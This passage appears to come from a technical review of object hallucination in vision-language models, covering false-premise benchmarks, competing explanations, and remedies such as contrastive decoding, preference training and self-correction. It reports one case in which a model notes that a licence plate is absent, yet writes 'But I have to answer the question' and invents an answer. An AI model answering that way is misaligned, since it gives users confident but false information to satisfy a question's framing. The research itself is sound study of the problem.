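A user's question can also introduce the error even when the model has been given an image. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh et al., 2026) tested this with four questions per image. For a baseball scene, the first three asked whether there was a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible). The fourth, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", assumed that the absent cap was there.

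On the 3,000 images with MSCOCO objects, five open models were right 92.5% to 98.6% of the time about present objects and 85.6% to 97.9% of the time about unrelated ones. Their accuracy fell to between 54.6% and 86.8% for objects that were plausible but absent. When the question assumed that such an object was there, the models rejected the assumption only 6.3% to 64.8% of the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the lowest score, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, had the highest.

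Khayatan and colleagues attribute the errors on plausible objects to learned associations between objects. But a plausible object can also resemble something in the picture, as a batter's helmet resembles a cap. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, separated these factors using 258 MSCOCO images. For each image, a model chose a visible object and an absent one that looks like it, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The researchers then asked four types of question:

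- Is the visible object in the image? ("Is the newspaper in the image?")
- Is the absent look-alike in the image? ("Is the magazine in the image?")
- Where is some other absent object? ("Is the television in the upper or lower half?")
- Where is the absent look-alike? ("Is the magazine in the upper or lower half?")

The evaluation covered ten models, five of which were also run with reasoning switched on, so they wrote out their thinking before answering. The table gives average accuracy in percent. For the questions about location, an answer is correct if it rejects the false premise.

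| Question | All 15 runs | Five models, no reasoning | Same five, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible object, existence | 97.4 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Absent look-alike, existence | 77.8 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Other absent object, location | 72.8 | 84.7 | 74.4 |
| Absent look-alike, location | 43.5 | 60.9 | 40.2 |

Resemblance and a false premise each lowered accuracy, and together they lowered it much further. With reasoning on, more than two thirds of the errors on the last question type involved objects that the same model had correctly rejected when asked directly. In those cases, the model could tell the magazine from the newspaper but still answered as if the magazine were there.

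Written reasoning helps explain how models come to describe absent objects. When asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that there was no licence plate, then added "But I have to answer the question". It considered which nearby sign the user might mean and answered "right". The extra reasoning let the model find a substitute for the missing object. More reasoning effort did not steadily improve accuracy for Seed-2.0-Lite and Seed-2.0-Mini, two models in which that effort can be adjusted.

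Reasoning helped on some questions. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on plain questions about look-alikes from 74.0% to 83.0%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 80.6% to 84.1%. Qwen3-VL-8B also became better at rejecting false premises about other absent objects. Reasoning clearly hurt on location questions about look-alikes, where all five models got worse.

Some of these errors may be attempts to be helpful. If someone asks where the magazine is and the picture shows a newspaper, a person might point to the newspaper. The questions also offer two locations and no option to say the object is missing. The core score therefore partly measures whether a model corrects the user, which is a different skill from recognising what is in the picture.

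Scores also depend somewhat on the judge model. Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the hardest questions fell from 68.6% to 54.3% under a second judge, which was stricter about answers that rejected the object and then gave a location anyway. The gap between ordinary absent objects and look-alikes was almost the same under both judges (28 to 29 points), so the main finding does not depend on the choice of judge. Wang and colleagues did not test any OpenAI, Anthropic or Google Gemini models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

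### The case for poor perception

The questions about look-alikes also provide some of the best evidence for the rival explanation. Even without a false premise, the average run in PVFH-Bench wrongly confirmed more than a fifth of the absent look-alikes. If a model mistakes a newspaper for a magazine, the language prior may decide the answer, but most of the error comes from the image.

Perception may also explain why invented objects tend to come late in a sentence, a pattern that researchers usually attribute to language. Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) found that these objects appeared at the sixth word of nine on average, and suspected that earlier words had triggered them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* that models may describe large, obvious objects first and leave the small ones, which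 are harder to recognise, until later.

When LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, hallucinations appeared much earlier in the caption. The perception account predicts this, but the result is not conclusive, because asking for barely visible objects may also encourage a model to invent some.

Chen and colleagues also sorted individual hallucinations by replacing the image with plain grey while keeping the caption the model had already written. If the model still predicted the absent object at the same point, they classed the error as language-based. If the prediction changed, they classed it as image-sensitive, and they expected most errors in this group to be visual.

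Detectors that read LLaVA-1.5-13B's internal signals were better at detecting language-based errors than those that used only its output probabilities, but they had no such advantage on image-sensitive errors. The sorting is imperfect because the saved caption still carries information from the original picture. If "sink" still appears with the grey image, it may depend on the word "kitchen", which the model generated from the original picture.

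Tests of newer models also suggest that poor perception is a cause. In Humanity's First Exam, perception errors caused most of the wrong answers. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* judged that neither company's models were "all that good" at understanding images. Neither source measured invented objects separately.

Neither poor perception nor a language prior is a good explanation for failures with several images. The models in the MIOH test did better when shown one image at a time. But poor perception of each image would hurt them either way, and a language prior would not obviously get stronger when the images are shown together.

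### Which errors does each account explain?

The language prior is the only plausible source of a description when there is no image. It also best explains why models mention typical objects when nothing similar is in the picture, such as the fork beside the broccoli, and it explains answers that match a well-known fact but contradict the picture, such as the seventh dwarf. Poor perception better explains confusions between similar objects when the question is neutral, and many errors about small or partly hidden objects.

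Hallucinations caused by false premises need a separate explanation, because a model may say an object is absent when asked directly, then describe it when a question assumes it is there. To avoid this error, the model has to check the user's assumption before answering. Better vision or weaker associations between objects would not fix it.

Many ordinary errors probably have more than one cause. A bag under a table might look like a dark shape that could also be a cat, and if the caption has already mentioned a cat bowl, the language prior will favour the cat. Either a sharper view of the shape or a weaker prior could prevent that mistake.

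## Which remedies work?

Training a model on its own mistakes and having it check and rewrite doubtful phrases have both reduced hallucination in tests against plain greedy decoding, but both can also remove true detail. The third kind of remedy in Huang and colleagues' survey, which changes only how the model selects words, needs no training but has mostly failed to beat greedy decoding.

### Changing how the model chooses words

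Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to subtract the language prior. The software adds noise to the image and runs the model a second time. The second run should lean more heavily on that prior, so a word that scores well in it is suspect. The new score for each word is

score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × noisy score

where α sets the strength of the subtraction and is usually 1. A second rule drops any word whose probability in the normal run is less than a fraction β of the top word's, and β is usually 0.1.

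Suppose the woman on the phone is sitting on a chair, and the model has just written "sitting on a". With invented scores for three candidate words, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Normal score | Normal probability | Noisy score | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bench | 3.0 | 54% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 25% |
| chair | 2.8 | 45% | 1.5 | 4.1 | 75% |
| saddle | −1.0 | 1% | −6.5 | 4.5 | dropped |

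Greedy decoding would have chosen "bench", but the subtraction makes "chair" more likely. Without the second rule, "saddle" would become the top word after the subtraction because its noisy score is so low. The rule excludes it because its normal probability of 1% is below the 5.4% cut-off.

Related methods build the second run differently. Instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, while self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the visual tokens that seem least informative.

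VCD raised scores on POPE, the yes-or-no test, and researchers took this as evidence that it worked. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that VCD mainly shifted answers towards "yes". On random questions about MSCOCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time, although half of the objects were present. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about images from another dataset, GQA, the model already answered "yes" too often, and VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

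Hallucination increased in both cases. The published figures imply that the share of absent objects the model said were present rose from about 2% to 8% on the MSCOCO questions and from 23% to 35% on the GQA ones. Accuracy improved on the MSCOCO questions only because the model also confirmed more of the objects that were there. POPE's original labels are biased towards "yes", which probably makes this kind of change look better than it is.

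The noisy image, which was meant to make the model hallucinate, mostly made it answer "no". Subtracting this bias pushed the model's answers towards "yes". Cruder methods with the same effect worked just as well. When Yin, Si and Wang changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close, accuracy on the MSCOCO questions reached 89.6%.

The β rule also inflates VCD's results in comparisons with random sampling. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether an image contained a cell phone, and it gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would get this wrong about one time in eleven. With β at 0.1, the cut-off is 9.1%, so the rule removes "yes" and the answer is always right, as with greedy decoding.

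Yin and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that this rule explains nearly all of the gain over sampling, because VCD beat the rule alone in all nine of their GQA comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. But greedy decoding is a better baseline than sampling, and on the adversarial GQA questions LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 80.9% with greedy decoding and 76.4% with VCD and sampling.

Bendre and colleagues extended the criticism to captions in July 2026. They counted the share of captions that named an absent object, using the CHAIR metric on 500 MSCOCO images:

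| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the β rule only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. VCD and SID still used sampling, so this comparison changes both the remedy and the way words are chosen. But Yin and colleagues had run VCD with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5 models' captions and related tasks, and it raised the share of faulty captions from 21.6% to 25.4%.

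Two further controls tested whether VCD's adjustment carries any information about the image. In the first, Bendre and colleagues replaced it with the same constant for all 9,000 POPE questions, so it could carry no information about any particular image. The best constant gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. They found it by trying values on the test itself, so it isn't a remedy either. In the second, they replaced the adjustment with random noise of similar size. The share of faulty captions was 51.4% with noise in place of VCD's adjustment and 51.5% with noise in place of SID's, as good as or better than with the original adjustments.

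Both controls used only LLaVA-1.5-7B, and with 500 images a difference of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The comparison with greedy decoding is more reliable because it also covers newer models.

NoLan, a method that Ren and colleagues published in February 2026, removes the image from the second run altogether. Its main version also recalculates α for every word:

α = 0.8 × [tanh(1/γ) + 1]

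Here γ is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two runs in each direction. NoLan subtracts more when the runs are more alike, because a word that hardly depends on the image is more suspect. At the average divergences that Ren and colleagues measured, α would differ only slightly between wrong answers (1.59) and right ones (1.45).

NoLan improved POPE accuracy by up to 8.4 points, but over a baseline that used sampling. On the MSCOCO questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, it scored 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.8% on the random, popular and adversarial versions, while Yin and colleagues reported 87.1%, 85.8% and 83.6% for plain greedy decoding. The set-ups may differ slightly, but the close match suggests that NoLan mostly makes sampling behave like greedy decoding. Multiplying the normal scores by 1 + α widens the gaps between them, which tends to favour the top word whatever the second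 run contains.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, NoLan raised accuracy on the random questions from 83.7% to 88.6%. The precision and recall figures imply that the model found more of the objects present (84%, up from 68%) but also hallucinated more, wrongly confirming 6.4% of the absent objects, up from 0.5%.

Some methods instead change the model's attention, the weights that control how much each visual or text token influences the next word. *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one of these, AGLA, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With AGLA, the model named an absent object in 43.0% of captions, compared with 50.0% for the unmodified model and 48.6% with VCD. AGLA may reduce hallucination, but shorter captions could also explain the lower rate, because the comparison doesn't show how many of the objects actually present its captions mentioned.

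Contrastive methods are also slower. In Ren and colleagues' timings, LLaVA-1.5-7B took 0.46 seconds per token normally, 0.63 with NoLan and 0.75 with VCD.

### Training on mistakes

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. One answer might be "A woman is sitting on a chair" and the other "A woman is sitting on a bench". In the most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), training reduces

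loss = −log σ( k × [ log( π(good) / π₀(good) ) − log( π(bad) / π₀(bad) ) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, k is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the good answer more than it originally did. Since both sentences begin with the same words, those words cancel out, and the training concentrates on "chair" and "bench".

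It helps if the training answers come from the model itself. Another system might invent an object, such as a bench, that this model would never have mentioned, and training the model to avoid that mistake would be pointless. A good answer from another source can also differ in length or style, and the model may learn to copy the style instead of checking the image.

HA-DPO, an early method of this kind, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with invented objects from 50.0% to 38.2%, according to Wu and colleagues. Coverage, the share of an image's labelled objects that a description mentions, fell only slightly on the AMBER test, from 51.0% to 49.8%. But on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 difficult open-ended questions, the hallucination rate rose from 54% to 60%.

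Coverage can fall much further. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, compared three newer preference methods on Qwen3-VL-4B with their own approach, which uses reinforcement learning and explicitly rewards coverage. All the models used greedy decoding. These are the AMBER results:

| Method | Absent objects as a share of those named | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
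| Original model | 8.0% | 60.8% | 74.2% |
| mDPO | 6.4% | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| OPA-DPO | 5.9% | 38.5% | 66.6% |
| SymMPO | 6.0% | 36.5% | 66.9% |
| SARGO | 3.9% | 36.7% | 76.2% |

The three preference methods reduced hallucination but lowered coverage by 5 to 8 points. SARGO halved the error rate per object and slightly increased coverage, but more than a third of its descriptions still contained a hallucination.

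In SARGO, the model writes eight descriptions of each training image, and a program scores them. Each description starts with a factual score of 1. The program subtracts 0.7 times the fraction of the object types mentioned that are absent from the image, and another 0.3 if any are absent. A description that mentions five types, one of them absent, therefore scores 1 − 0.14 − 0.3 = 0.56. The program then compares the description's coverage with that of the original model's description. If the original mentioned six of the labelled types and the new one mentions three, the new one keeps half of its factual score. The program also penalizes very short or repetitive descriptions.

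A second step adjusts how strongly each word is reinforced. Ordinary reinforcement learning applies the same reward or penalty to every word of a description, so a penalty for one invented bench can also make the correct "woman" and "phone" less likely in future. SARGO recomputes the probability of each word in the model's description with the image's labels and human captions added to the prompt. Words that become more probable receive more of any reward and less of any penalty.

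This step seems to matter, because the same scoring without it left 7.2% of named objects absent from the image and lowered coverage to 71.5%. However, SARGO's reward counts absent and missed object types in much the same way as the tests do, so it trains directly for a good score. In a broader evaluation assisted by GPT-4, the share of sentences containing a hallucination still fell from 34.5% to 13.7%. Li and colleagues also report that general ability held up on two broad benchmarks, MME and MMStar.

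Rewarding a model for each visual fact it gets right may also improve its reasoning. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn reference answers for 50,248 examples into checklists. Some items concern what is in the image, and others concern the reasoning or the user's instructions. A judge model marks each item separately, and the score becomes part of the reward.

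The experiments started from Qwen3-VL-8B after extra fine-tuning. Training that rewarded only correct final answers raised its average on general and academic questions from 64.9% to 66.3%, and adding the checklists raised it to 68.0%. The ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B had scored 67.6%, so the net gain was only 0.4 points. The gain over the ordinary model was larger on visual maths, charts and logic, from 58.6% to 62.5%. None of these benchmarks measures hallucination directly. The judge has no access to the image, so mistakes in a checklist carry over into the reward.

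### Checking the answer

Woodpecker, from 2023, was an early method for correcting a finished answer. It uses several outside models, in five stages, to check the text against the image and rewrite it. Wu and colleagues found that it reduced the share of faulty captions from 50.0% to 45.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They suspect that one round of correction is often not enough to fix a poor first draft.

REVERSE trains a single model to check its text as it writes. The training data contain 6.8 million question-answer pairs, 2.9 million of which have deliberately wrong answers. Simple rules or GPT-4o-mini created these by replacing a correct phrase with a plausible false one, such as "a red plastic cup" with "a green glass bottle". A marker after each key phrase labels it as confident or doubtful. The loss skips the words inside false phrases, so the model learns to flag these phrases without learning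 to write them.

When the model later describes an image, the software watches the probability of the "doubtful" marker. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a probability above 0.003 triggers a correction:

1. The software deletes the text back to the last confident phrase.
2. It adds a hint to the question listing the doubtful phrases, and the model tries again with more randomness in its choice of words.
3. After ten failed attempts, it goes back to the end of the previous sentence.
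4. After 50 attempts in total, it gives up and returns the text with a warning.

The threshold controls how cautious the model is. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at the normal threshold and at one ten times stricter. The first column of figures comes from MSCOCO captions, and the others come from AMBER.

| Method | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects as a share of those named | Coverage |
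|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 7.8% | 51.0% |
| Woodpecker | 45.8% | 6.9% | 48.9% |
| REVERSE, normal | 37.0% | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| REVERSE, strict | 13.6% | 4.0% | 26.9% |

At the normal setting, REVERSE reduced hallucination with no loss of coverage. The strict setting has a far better score in the first column, but its descriptions mentioned about half as many of the true objects. The error rate per object fell by about half, so much of the remaining improvement came from mentioning fewer objects. The better setting depends on the use. A blind person looking for a lost bag may prefer a guess to no answer, while someone asking about a medicine dose probably would not.

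REVERSE's gains were smaller on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Faulty captions fell from 45.8% to 39.4%, but the AMBER error rate barely changed, from 7.7% to 7.5%. REVERSE did not improve results on yes-or-no questions, since there is little to rewrite in a one-word answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score stayed at 85.9.

On HaloQuest, a test with many misleading questions, REVERSE raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on questions with false premises from 17.1% to 31.8%. Part of this gain may come from a second prompt, which asked the model to point out the false premise or missing information whenever REVERSE returned an empty answer. Accuracy on questions that were difficult only because the relevant details were hard to see fell from 39.5% to 31.5%, because the model sometimes declined to answer when it could have been right.

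The software went back to rewrite text in 63% of 1,004 test descriptions. Wu and colleagues call the overhead manageable but don't give timings, so the added time is unclear. Training took 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

### What a fair test needs

A remedy should first beat greedy decoding on the same model. For yes-or-no questions, researchers should also report the share of "yes" answers and, as Yin and colleagues recommend, how many correct answers the remedy turned into wrong ones. A constant shift towards "yes" or "no" is a useful control, because any method that uses the image ought to beat it.

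Corrected labels matter most when score differences are small. POPE's labelling errors could easily produce a gain as small as VCD's 1.5 points on MSCOCO, and rescoring the same answers with RePOPE's labels would take very little effort.

Evaluations of captions need to measure coverage, the share of labelled objects mentioned, because a caption that mentions more objects has more chances to contain a hallucination. In the published AMBER results, 60.8% of descriptions from Qwen3-VL-4B contained a hallucination, compared with 36.4% from the much older LLaVA-1.5-7B. But Qwen3-VL-4B also mentioned 74.2% of the labelled objects, compared with 51.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its error rate per object was almost the same (8.0% compared with 7.8%).

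Finally, a remedy has to help current models. The best HaloQuest score with REVERSE was 45.1%, on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2024, scored 63.2% and 77.9% without it. A remedy that improves LLaVA-1.5 may correct a weakness that later models no longer have, so testing it on LLaVA-1.5 alone is weak evidence of whether it is still useful.
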